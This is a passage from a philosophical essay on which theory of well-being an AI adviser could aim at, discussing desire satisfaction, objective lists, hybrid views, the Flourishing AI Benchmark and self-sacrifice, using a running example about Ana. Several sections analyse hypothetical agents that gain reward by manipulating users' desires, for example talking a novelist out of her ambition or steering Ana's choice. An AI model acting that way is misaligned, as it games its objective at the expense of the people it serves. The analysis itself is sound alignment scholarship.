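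In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of a language model that ranged from avoiding a relationship with the user to seeking one. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version or another for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet the people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their intentions to seek AI companionship in future grew. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

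So people came to want something more while they enjoyed it less. On the simple desire theory this is a gain, because they have a new desire that a chatbot can satisfy at any hour. Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction might exclude some of this desire. The changes were modest, and four weeks is too short to tell whether the new desire would crowd out others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 paper that favours personalised AI, warns of a commercial version it calls preference laundering, in which a system gradually moves its users towards wanting what suits its owner and then gives them what they want.

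### Which desires should count

The obvious remedy is to give the AI no credit for satisfying desires it created. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation the AI tries to maximise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
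| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of her desires as it would have been | Often allows only inaction |
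| Myopic reward | The person at the next moment only | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

They find that each of the eight either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be of much use. They assumed the AI already knew all the reward functions and how those functions change, so better data would not remove the difficulty.

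A desire theorist may reply that only the original desires count. The novel then scores higher than replacement, 3 to 0. But the agent may end up serving desires the person no longer has. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An agent that serves his original desire encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although he now scores every step at −10. The agent has changed his desires as a side effect of satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learned what its user, Charlie, wanted when he still endorsed his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even after he rejected them.

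The agent could count only present desires, asking the woman each morning what she wants that day and looking no further ahead. It would then have no reason to spend months talking her out of her novel, but it could still use influence that works within a day. Clickbait attracts attention immediately and reduces trust only later, so an agent that plans one step ahead will always choose it. If the agent's actions change her desires, it will serve the new ones the next morning.

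Counting only uninfluenced desires looks more promising, because it addresses what seems wrong with the jigsaws. The agent would consider only what a person would have wanted if the agent had never existed. However, other pressures also shape what people want. The girl in the village lost her desire for school without any AI's influence, so an agent that deferred to her uninfluenced desires at thirty would leave her situation unchanged. The rule also forbids much of what people want from teachers and therapists, who are supposed to change what their pupils and patients care about.

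Another reply is to stop adding up separate desires and ask which whole life a person most wants to lead. Heathwood notes that someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of desire. Suppose the agent could give a man a craving of strength 2 for a certain biscuit every morning, and always supply the biscuit. The sum would rise by 2 × 365 = 730 points a year, but he may well prefer a life without the craving. If so, the whole-life view correctly implies that the agent should not give it to him. This offers little protection against a persuasive agent, because his preference about his whole life is also a desire, and the agent can influence it too.

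Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The AI therefore doesn't have to choose between the versions. Among the policies that pass, it must pick one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. The jigsaw plan fails because the novelist scores it at 0 and doing nothing at 3. A plan to help her revise her manuscript would pass if it raised her chance of success to 0.5, because she would score it at 5 and the jigsaw lover would not mind.

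But suppose the agent could also have talked her into finding the idea of publishing embarrassing. That version of her would veto the help. A more persuasive agent can bring about more versions of her, so it faces more vetoes. The rule might forbid a very persuasive agent from doing anything.

Later work mostly accepts that AI will change what people want, and tries to identify which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, such as those that come from thinking a case through, from illegitimate ones that an AI might do better to ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that alignment methods still tend to assume that preferences don't change, so a system fitted closely to its users' past preferences will serve them less and less well as the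 world changes.

Kanwal and Tran go furthest towards a replacement. They agree that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and think that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. Their AI would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The AI measures how far these layers disagree at each step t, D(t), and must keep the discounted total, Σ γᵗD(t), below a fixed tolerance. Another limit, on endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied with how things went when she looks back from the end.

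Neither of these limits would protect the novelist. Replacing her ambition with jigsaws removes a conflict between her goals and her wish for a quiet evening, so the total disagreement falls. And since she looks back with the desires the agent gave her, she is likely to be satisfied. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation directly, and her protection would depend mostly on that limit. Their target is no longer only the satisfaction of desires, because their measure of well-being also includes objective aspects of flourishing.

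The novelist's case makes it hard to say whether people could endorse desire satisfaction as an AI's account of their good. She would reject the agent's plan before the agent starts work, but approve of it afterwards. If manipulation produced her later approval, it doesn't count as endorsement. But an agent that aims only at satisfying desires ignores that distinction and counts her approval as another satisfied desire.

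### What this agent would do for Ana

Suppose Ana's desire to nurse her father at home until he dies has a strength of 9, and she has a 0.6 chance of managing it. Her desire to keep her easy job has a strength of 4, and she is certain to satisfy it. Multiplying strength by probability gives nursing a score of 5.4 and the job a score of 4, so the agent would draft her letter of resignation. A pill to remove her guilt would not change these scores, because she still would not be nursing her father. So far, this agent treats Ana much better than the one that counted pleasure.

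A more persuasive agent would find a plan that scores higher than 5.4. Each evening it could tell Ana how tired she looked and how good the local nurses were, until her desire to nurse him had fallen to 2 and her desire to keep the job had risen to 7. Staying at work would then score 7, and Ana would probably thank the agent for its advice.

If the agent went by her original desires, its behavior would depend heavily on when she first switched it on. If she had done so ten years earlier, when she always took the comfortable option, it would try to keep her at her desk. If it went by her uninfluenced desires, it would have to work out what she would have wanted without its advice, but she asked for advice because she had not made up her mind. Under ParetoUD, the agent would have to satisfy both an Ana who resented every hour of nursing and an Ana who despised herself for staying at work. The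 first would veto any help with leaving and the second any help with staying, so the agent would not draft the letter or answer her question.

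## A list of goods as the AI's target

An AI that measures how well a woman's life is going by her satisfied desires can raise her score by changing what she wants. This doesn't work on an objective list theory, because some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, lists knowledge, being a good parent, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty as possible goods, and being betrayed, deceived or manipulated as possible bad things.

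With a list like this, the agent would have little reason to talk the novelist into jigsaws. A finished jigsaw is a much smaller achievement than a published novel, however much she has come to want it, and manipulating her would count against the plan. The list also explains why the case of the girl who stopped wanting to go to school was sad, since she kept missing out on knowledge even after she stopped minding.

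Parfit points out that desire theorists and list theorists could agree about what is good for everyone and still disagree about why. A desire theorist would say that deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while a list theorist would say that they don't want it because it is bad for them. The two would disagree about a man John Rawls imagined, who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If his informed preferences determine what is good for him, counting grass is best for him. A desire theorist might reply that no such man exists. Parfit thinks this defence is inadequate because anyone who admits that the man would be worse off has already abandoned the theory.

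### Choosing the goods

Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* lists five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each candidate by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. The candidate fails if the life with more of it is no better for the person living it. Even if that life is better, the reason matters, since extra achievement might help only by bringing extra pleasure. Hooker thinks achievement passes, because some people sacrifice pleasure and friends for it and others never learn that they succeeded.

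He leaves the appreciation of beauty off the list. If beauty is a matter of taste, like the deliciousness of pears, then finding more of it benefits people only through pleasure or friendship. If beauty is objective, then appreciating it is a kind of important knowledge, which the list already includes.

Hooker also leaves living a morally good life off his list. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or no pleasure, but not for people just because they behave badly. Hooker tentatively infers that we don't really believe being good is a separate benefit, though he admits we might also withhold sympathy from bad people because we think they deserve to be badly off. Parfit's sample list does include moral goodness, so a designer has to choose between them. An agent with Parfit's list would tell Korva, the student who loved meat, that giving it up was good for her in at least one way,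 while an agent with Hooker's list would tell her so only if it considered her self-denial an achievement.

Perfectionists try to explain what the goods have in common. They hold that well-being consists at least partly in excellence, which those who follow Aristotle take to mean exercising characteristically human capacities well. On this view, friendship is good for people because making friends is part of a fully human life. Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, accepts that the view has some appeal. Blindness, for example, seems a great loss to a person whatever her goals are.

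Haybron thinks perfectionism is false, and his main example is Angela, a 62-year-old British diplomat. She is about to retire to Tuscany when her government asks her to help prevent a war. She could reasonably refuse, but she accepts and works for another six years. The job takes more skill and virtue than retirement would, so a perfectionist apparently has to conclude that she is better off for taking it. Haybron thinks she obviously gave up some of her own good. Some Aristotelians reply that a truly virtuous person never regards acting well as a sacrifice. But if her colleagues took her decision for granted, Angela would be right to feel insulted, which is hard to explain if she gave nothing up.

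In another of Haybron's cases, an artist called Frank adopts a severely disabled boy whose parents have died. Frank's life becomes more admirable, but he has to give up sailing, chess, his jazz group and his more ambitious art, so he exercises fewer of his capacities. An agent that aimed at Frank's virtue would recommend the adoption, but one that aimed at developing his abilities would probably advise against it. Perfectionists need a single idea of excellence that covers both virtue and the development of abilities.

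Haybron argues that well-being concerns how far someone succeeds in her goals, in a broad sense that includes what she responds to with pleasure or pain, while excellence concerns how well she performs. A girl with a gift for the violin could become superb at it while hating every minute. I find this objection to perfectionism alone persuasive, but a list that includes both excellence and pleasure can allow that the violin does her more harm than good.

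Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum count opportunities instead. In their capabilities approach, a person's functionings are what she actually does and is, such as being well fed, and her capabilities are the functionings really open to her. Someone who fasts may be as hungry as someone who starves, but the person fasting could eat. The girl in the village lacked the capability to go to school, whatever she came to want.

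Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and affiliation with other people, and argues that a just society owes every citizen enough of each. Sen declines to fix a list and leaves the choice to public discussion. People who live very differently can accept the same list because nobody has to use a capability. A monk, for example, can agree that everyone should be free to marry. This makes the approach attractive as an account of what governments owe people, but less useful to an adviser. Ana can already keep her job or nurse her father, and a list of capabilities does not help her choose. An agent that tried to maximize her options might advise her against any serious commitment.

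### Turning the list into a score

An agent cannot maximise a list of goods until somebody decides how to measure and combine them. Suppose one life scores 9 out of 10 for pleasure, 9 for achievement and 1 for friendship, while another scores 6 for each. If the agent adds the scores, the first life wins by 19 to 18. If the designer doubles the weight of friendship, the second wins by 24 to 20. If the agent instead takes the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), the second wins by 6 to 4.3. A minimum of 5 for each good would rule out the first life. Nussbaum similarly does not let plenty of one capability make up for too little of another.

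Hooker gives a reason not to add up marks for each good with fixed weights. Each good benefits a person less the more of it she already has, so someone with many achievements and no friends would gain hugely from a first friend. He imagines an aunt or uncle who can pay either for a niece's week at the beach or for a week off work so that a nephew can finish a musical score. The better gift depends on how much pleasure the niece already has and how much the nephew has already achieved. This is a good argument for diminishing returns, but a designer can't work out from it how fast they diminish.

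### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, had to make these choices for the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well AI models' answers support human flourishing. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations, directed the work. The benchmark has seven dimensions:

- character, including virtues such as courage
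- relationships with friends and other people close to the user
- happiness, both from day to day and with life as a whole
- a sense that life has meaning
- health of body and mind
- finances, especially freedom from worry about basic expenses
- faith, including religious practice

The first five goods come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He looked for things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. Financial stability is not wanted for its own sake, but VanderWeele added it to a longer version of his measure because it helps the other goods to last.

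The original benchmark had 1,229 questions, and more than three quarters of them had a correct answer. The rest were requests for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save. Other language models, each playing an expert in one dimension, graded the advice with 25 yes-or-no questions of different weights. Advice received 5 points for fitting at least three quarters of a dimension's principles, 2 for exceptional compassion and 0.25 for being concise. It lost 100 for promoting harmful behaviour, which always reduced the final mark to zero. These models also graded advice on any other dimension they thought relevant, so advice to discuss retirement savings with one's family could receive a mark for relationships.

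A model's score on a dimension is the geometric mean of three marks, for factual questions, advice on that subject, and relevant advice on other subjects. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues used geometric means to keep a model's strengths from masking its weaknesses. They set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment and admit that the figure is "somewhat arbitrary". The threshold is also very demanding, because the published weights add up to 30.25 but the formula divides by 32.5, so advice that earned every available point would get only 93.

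None of the 28 models reached 90. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, and the average was 60. Average scores by dimension ranged from 81 for finances to 35 for faith. On faith, o3 got 74% of the factual questions right but scored 43 for its advice on faith and 25 for the faith content of its other advice, for a combined faith score of 43. Without the faith dimension, its overall score would have been 78.

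Hilliard and colleagues added faith for two reasons. The first is that research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more in other parts of life. This suggests at most that faith is good as a means to other goods, and VanderWeele himself treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. The second and better reason is that communion with God is often central to what religious people mean by flourishing. But that is a reason to count faith for religious people, and the benchmark counts it for everyone.

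Later versions of the benchmark show how much people can disagree about an item they have agreed to list. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) cut the benchmark to 807 questions and added a Christian version. This version has the same questions and dimensions, but the judges play Christian experts and apply Christian criteria. In December 2025, 20 models averaged 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. The average for health fell only from 80 to 75, but the average for faith fell from 79 to 48.

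One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model recommended forgiveness for the sake of the person's own healing, perhaps with the help of a journal or a therapist. The Christian judges marked this down as self-interested. They preferred an answer that also encouraged forgiveness but based it on Scripture and suggested prayer. Atheists might well object to listing faith as a good, while some Christians would find the general version too thin to count as faith. Dropping it would satisfy the atheists but leave out what many believers consider the most important part of their lives. Both groups might accept listing the opportunity to practise a religion, as a capability, though believers could reasonably say that the opportunity is not what they value.

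In the latest evaluation, from June 2026, the best of 36 models scored 83 or 84 on the general version and 78 on the Christian one, according to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026). Small changes between evaluations mean little because the judges are inconsistent. They judged that 24% of one model's answers on other subjects were relevant to faith in December and 39% in June, and Gloo does not know why. Gloo, which directed the choice of goods, also trains its own models on Christian material and reports that they beat others by more than 30 points on faith.

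The benchmark grades answers, but a developer could use the same formula to score people's lives. Suppose an atheist scores 1 out of 10 for faith and 8 for health. Raising her faith to 2 would increase her overall score by about 10%, while raising her health to 9 would increase it by less than 2%. An agent with this target would therefore put considerable effort into making her religious.

### Goods that leave a person cold

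The atheist could make Railton's complaint about alienation. Railton argued in 1986 that something is good in itself for a person only if it is linked to something that would appeal to them, at least a little, if they were thinking clearly and knew the facts. (He developed this condition into a theory about what a better-informed version of the person would want for them.) A list theorist who tells the atheist that church is good for her, although nothing about it appeals to her, seems to be describing what is good for someone else.

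The strength of this objection depends on what kind of connection it requires. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo rejects a strict reading, on which something can be good for a person only if she values it, because babies and dogs can benefit from things without being able to value anything. He prefers a reading on which having the thing must involve some positive feeling in connection with it. On this reading, a woman whose religion only shames her and whose job only bores her gets no basic benefit from either. Friendship can stay on the list because nobody can have a friend without feeling some warmth, but knowledge and religion have to come off because people can have them and feel nothing.

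Some objectivists accept the objection and shorten the list. Guy Fletcher's list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and he argues that each of these already involves the person's engagement. This avoids alienation, but knowledge is no longer a basic good, so the list explains less directly what the girl lost when she gave up on school.

Hooker keeps knowledge on the list and rejects the objection. He describes a woman who resents a relationship for years and then realises that it was one of the most significant things in her life. If she is right, the relationship was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had died before realising it. Her resentment was a real but separate loss. The example is convincing partly because she eventually changes her mind. If she had understood the relationship clearly and still resented it, her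 verdict would be evidence against Hooker's. An AI that accepted his argument could also dismiss any complaint by predicting that the person would eventually be grateful, or by deciding that gratitude was unnecessary.

Hybrid theorists hold that something is good for a person only if it is a real good and the person likes it. Parfit ends his discussion with such a view. Hedonists notice that knowledge without any enjoyment seems worthless and conclude that only the enjoyment has value. Parfit replies that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. He suggests that what is good for people may be to have knowledge, love or beauty while strongly wanting them, with either half alone having little or no value. Joseph Raz defends a related view, which Hooker sums up as "subjective engagement with objective value".

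A designer could approximate this by having the agent score each activity from 0 to 10 for its real worth and from 0 to 1 for how much the person warms to it, then multiply the two scores. An electric current that produces bliss scores 0 × 1 = 0, church for an atheist might score 8 × 0 = 0, and a friendship worth 8 that the person warms to at 0.9 scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Many people could probably endorse this method, because it rules out both wireheading and forced religious practice.

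Hooker objects that multiplying leaves out small pleasures. If a man called Ajay discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed, his life surely goes slightly better, though the drink is unrelated to any worthwhile goal. Raz would say such pleasures add nothing unless they fit into the person's way of life. Hooker seems right about Ajay, and a designer could give plain pleasure a small score of its own. A harder problem is that the agent can again gain by changing people. Raising the atheist's warmth towards church from 0 to 0.5 would raise her score for church from 0 to 4. This need not be sinister, since parents and teachers also try to make children like what is good for them. But whether the atheist could accept it would depend on how the agent did it.

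### What this agent would do for Ana

An agent with Hooker's list might give Ana's three years the following marks out of ten.

| Good | Keeping the job | Nursing her father |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 1 |
| Friendship, including family | 4 | 9 |
| Achievement | 4 | 7 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 24 | 26 |
| Geometric mean | 4.7 | 4.1 |

If the designer had chosen to add the marks, the agent would draft Ana's letter of resignation. With the geometric mean, it would advise her to stay at work, because the low mark for pleasure would greatly reduce the overall score for resigning. Nothing Ana said about her wishes would affect the choice of formula, and talking her out of her wish to nurse him would not by itself change the marks.

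On a hybrid theory, Ana's attitudes would matter. She might never think of caring for her father as an achievement, and she might not value her achievements at work either. If the agent left out achievement for that reason and added up the other goods, the job would score higher, by 20 to 19.

None of these totals includes Ana's father's comfort. It is probably the first reason she would give for wanting to leave her job, but the agent would count it only if it gave her pleasure or brought the two of them closer.

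## What people value beyond their own welfare

Ana's father wakes in pain most nights and has forgotten it by morning. Ana sleeps through it and will never find out. A pump that gives him his painkiller overnight would cost as much as the holiday she has been saving for. An agent that had all this information and maximised Ana's own welfare would probably book the holiday, since his pain barely affects how her life goes. If someone showed Ana the decision, she would be appalled, even after learning that the agent had used the correct theory of well-being, because she wants her father to be out of pain for his sake.

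On some theories of welfare, the pump would be slightly good for Ana. If looking after him well is one of her achievements, his bad nights diminish it. But the agent would then count his pain only to the extent that it diminished her achievement, and a fortnight in the sun might easily outweigh that.

### Self-sacrifice

People who talk about sacrifice already assume that what is good for a person and what she values can come apart. Robert Adams, as Heathwood reports, calls a desire idealistic when someone gives up some of her own welfare for virtue, knowledge, dignity or other people. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that one popular theory makes such sacrifices impossible. The theory identifies a person's interest with what she would most want to do, all things considered, if she had complete information. The argument runs as follows:

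1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, the person knows what it will cost her, and some alternative would have been better for her.
2. If the act is voluntary, it is what she most wants to do.
3. According to the theory, what an informed person most wants to do is best for her.
4. So no alternative would have been better for her, and she has sacrificed nothing.

Overvold describes a father of modest means who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He ends his life so that his insurance will pay for it, and his sons graduate and live happily. The preference theory of welfare implies that this was the best outcome for him, because he knew the facts and preferred it. Almost anyone would say he gave up the rest of a decent life for his sons. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) lists about a dozen philosophers who have raised the same objection,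 including Amartya Sen, who called the theory "definitional egoism" in 1977.

The second step looks doubtful, since people sometimes act from duty against their desires. Overvold replies in a note that "want" here covers any motive, including a sense of duty. This makes the second step true by definition, but it makes the third step, which belongs to the theory, much harder to believe. There is no obvious reason why acting on a motive of any kind should benefit the person who has it.

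Overvold's own remedy is to count a desire as bearing on a person's interest only if what she wants could not happen unless she existed at the time. The father's wish for a good dinner counts, but his wish for his sons to graduate does not, because they can graduate without him. Heathwood objects that this test is too strict. If your heart's desire tonight is for your team to win, and it wins, he argues, the evening went well for you in at least that respect, although the team could have won without you. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, repeats the objection that the test is too loose. Nobody can do her duty without existing, so the test counts a wish to do one's duty as self-interested even when the duty is ruinous.

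Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory was one of Overvold's targets, stopped defining a person's welfare in terms of desires. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he measures how good an event is for someone by the gratification it would bring her if she were fully informed. To sacrifice herself, she must accept less gratification and believe she is doing so for someone else's benefit.

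Heathwood prefers to keep every desire and change how the theory uses them. It should compare possible lives by adding up the desires a person would satisfy and frustrate in each, rather than by which life she prefers now. The father preferred to die, but he would have satisfied far more desires in a long life, so his death was worse for him.

The same method works for smaller sacrifices. Heathwood describes Alice, who badly wants to go dancing at a disco on Friday night but decides to help at a soup kitchen. She may be giving up welfare even though she seems to be getting what she most wants, because the disco would have given her new desires. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she satisfies a desire to help of strength 6 and frustrates a desire to dance of strength 4, for a score of +2. At the disco she would want to hear the song that was playing, dance with the person in front of her and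 finish her drink. If those desires had a total strength of 9 and she still had a frustrated desire of strength 3 to be helping, she would score +6, so by helping she gave up four points of welfare. If a critic stipulates that her desires would have stayed the same at the disco, Heathwood replies that it is then much less clear that she sacrificed anything.

This is a good defence of the desire theory as a theory of welfare, but an agent that used the theory to maximise Alice's welfare would send her to the disco. To allow for self-sacrifice, Heathwood accepts that an informed person can prefer what is worse for her, so the theory no longer guarantees that an agent aiming at her good will do what she wants.

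### Where a person's welfare stops

What people value can differ from what is good for them even when no sacrifice is involved. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and later, without Parfit's knowledge, the stranger recovers. If satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this the scope problem. James Griffin, whom Barrett quotes, says it arises because people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world".

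A desire theorist can solve the problem by leaving out desires like this one. Parfit describes a Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, and tests it on an exile who can never hear from his children. If he simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, the theory implies that his own life is no worse. But suppose he worked hard to be a good parent, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes. Then he has failed at one of the things he most wanted to do well, and the theory implies that this is bad for him even if he never knows.

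Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, reaches a similar result by replacing desires with aims. Someone who idly wishes a distant star to be made of certain elements gains nothing if it is. An astronomer does gain if the star confirms a theory she has spent her life on, as long as the theory was worth working on. Someone who admires a woman from afar and hopes her struggles will end in success is not made better off by her success. On Scanlon's view, much of Ana's nursing counts toward her welfare after all, because looking after her father well is one of her main aims, but whatever she merely hopes will happen to him does not count.

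Barrett's solution is simpler. A desire involves a person who has it, an object and a strength, and Barrett adds a fourth element, the person for whose sake she wants the object. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake, or for his own. On Barrett's theory, something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. The stranger's recovery is therefore not good for Parfit, because he wanted it for the stranger's sake. A child's recovery may be good for the parents, because parents often want their children to be well for the parents' own sake as well as the children's, like the parent who says "please wear a helmet for me".

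The solution is plausible, but it would be hard to build into an AI. Barrett thinks that wanting something for a particular person's sake is probably a basic psychological fact, which we can't define in other terms. Two fathers who fill in the same application form for their daughters may be doing it for different people's sakes, and an AI that observed only their behavior could not tell them apart.

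Even if the AI could tell, it would give Ana worse advice. The agent that counted all her desires gave nursing her father a score of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and keeping her job a score of 4. Suppose 6 of those 9 points are for her father's sake and 3 are for her own, while she wants the job entirely for her own sake. An agent that followed Barrett would score nursing at 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and advise her to stay at work. The narrower theory leads to this worse advice even though it is the better account of her welfare.

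In his later work, Sen suggests keeping two accounts of how a person is doing. One covers her well-being. The other covers what he calls her agency, her success in bringing about the things she has reason to value, whether or not they concern her own life. If Ana resigns and her father dies peacefully at home, she may do badly in terms of well-being but well in terms of agency. An AI with both accounts would at least detect the conflict, but it would still need a way to decide between them, which a theory of well-being doesn't supply.

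### Deciding about one's own life

Scanlon also explains in his lecture why he thinks people have little need for the idea of welfare when they decide about their own lives. He calls well-being an inclusive good, meaning that it is made up of things that are good in their own right, not because they contribute to it.

Scanlon does not think that our experience of sacrifice supports one argument for why well-being still matters as a category. The argument is that a person can make up for one loss of well-being with another gain, while a loss for someone else's sake remains a loss. But giving up comfort now for our own health in twenty years feels like a sacrifice, much as giving it up for a friend does. In both cases we lose something we have reason to want for something we judge more important.

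Scanlon also thinks that the boundaries of our own well-being are unclear, and that we have no reason to make them precise. Good friends don't help each other for selfish reasons, but they do feel each other's losses as their own. As long as we care about our friends, we don't need to work out how much we benefit from helping them.

This seems right about Ana, who can nurse her father for years without asking how much of it is for herself. But an agent that maximises her welfare has to work out how much of his comfort is part of her own good before it can compare the pump with the holiday, and the answer may decide what it buys. Scanlon allows that the idea of well-being is more useful to a benefactor, such as a parent or a friend, and an AI assistant is in some ways like one. But Ana has asked the assistant to help with her decision, and she isn't making that decision as her own benefactor.

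Darwall defines a person's welfare from the point of view of someone who cares about her, which helps explain why it can differ from what she values. Ana's best friend cares about Ana and wants her to sleep, but Ana cares about her father and wants to get up when he calls.

Connie Rosati objected that the definition may be circular, because wanting something for Ana's sake may just mean wanting it as something good for her. Barrett argues that the two are different, giving the example of a parent who tells an adult child living in "debauchery and villainy" that he wants the child to be a good person, for the child's own sake, even if it makes the child worse off. If the parent's wish makes sense, it answers Rosati's objection but raises another problem for Darwall, because people who care about someone apparently want more for her than welfare. For example, a good friend of Ana's might well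 tell her to get some sleep and then offer to sit with her father.

### When people would not choose the happier option

These arguments rely on a few philosophers' judgements about invented cases. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) put more ordinary choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, the choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep, and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed six. For each scenario, most respondents said both which option would make them happier or more satisfied with life and which they would choose.

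The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The table shows some of the results and leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| A or B | People asked | Same answer to both questions | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | Patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
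| More sleep or more pay | Students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the fare | Students | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Sociable college or selective college | Students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Concert or birthday | Students | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Concert or duty | Patients | 81% | 7% | 12% |

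The disagreements went both ways about equally for the apple and the orange, as random slips would, but mainly one way in most of the other scenarios. Some people may have given different answers only because they noticed they were answering two questions. When Benjamin and colleagues put each question to separate groups, the average difference between the answers fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so this explains only part of the pattern.

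The reversals were not mainly noble sacrifices. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier. In the last row of the table, more of the patients chose the concert while expecting to be happier doing their duty than chose duty while expecting to be happier at the concert.

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. It alone accounted for 38% of the variation, while the other eleven aspects together accounted for 21% and all twelve for 41%. A one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for the family's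 happiness and 0.06 for social status.

An AI that aimed at people's happiness would therefore agree with their choices about five times out of six. But the agreement was weaker for the most important decisions. Benjamin and colleagues based four of the scenarios on decisions that students had named as important in their own lives, including which college to attend and which career to pursue. For careers, people's choices matched the option they expected to make them happier only 62% of the time, and adding the other aspects raised the explained variation in choices from 24% to 37%. An AI that relied on expected happiness would do well at minor choices, such as which fruit to eat, but people would often reject its advice about their careers.

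Agreement also doesn't show that happiness was the reason for the choice. If Ana would be happier at home and her father would be more comfortable with her there, she will choose to be at home whichever she cares about. Her choice can show which matters to her only if the two conflict, and whether they conflict depends on what each option offers. Some of the patients chose between income and leaving a legacy at three different salaries. About 12% gave conflicting answers at each salary, but 22% did so for at least one of the three.

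Some psychologists regard the reversals as mistakes that people make because they pay too much attention to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. This may well be true of some of the people who chose money over sleep. But only 7% of the students said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many of those who explained their choices mentioned their family's or friends' happiness, or long-term goals.

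A pilot question at the end of a repeat survey asked students to compare a world with women's expanded political and economic freedoms to a world without them. Among students who chose the world where they expected to be less happy, more chose the one with these freedoms than the one without. This result is harder to explain by a weakness for money.

The study directly compares choice with expected happiness, not with welfare. Someone who thinks achievement or a sense of purpose is good for people could say that many of the students chose what was best for them. The answers about family are better evidence of a gap between welfare and value, though a person may count her family's happiness as part of her own good.

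Later work suggests that survey questions about well-being don't cleanly separate people's own welfare from that of others. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) used two surveys to ask roughly 4,500 Americans what they had been thinking of when they answered questions about how happy or satisfied they were. On average, people gave most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family, and less or none to anyone further away. They gave their family much more weight when the question asked about "family" well-being instead of "personal" well-being. Their answers to the usual questions about happiness and life satisfaction mostly reflected the present, but also the past and, to a lesser extent, the future. Only a question about happiness yesterday came close to measuring a single period.

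People may not know how they arrived at their answers, so these reports could be wrong. But if the reports are roughly right, an AI that tried to raise Ana's reported life satisfaction would be promoting a mixture of her own good and her family's, and the mix would depend on how the question was worded. The AI would also have no reason to buy the pump, since his forgotten pain could not affect her answers.

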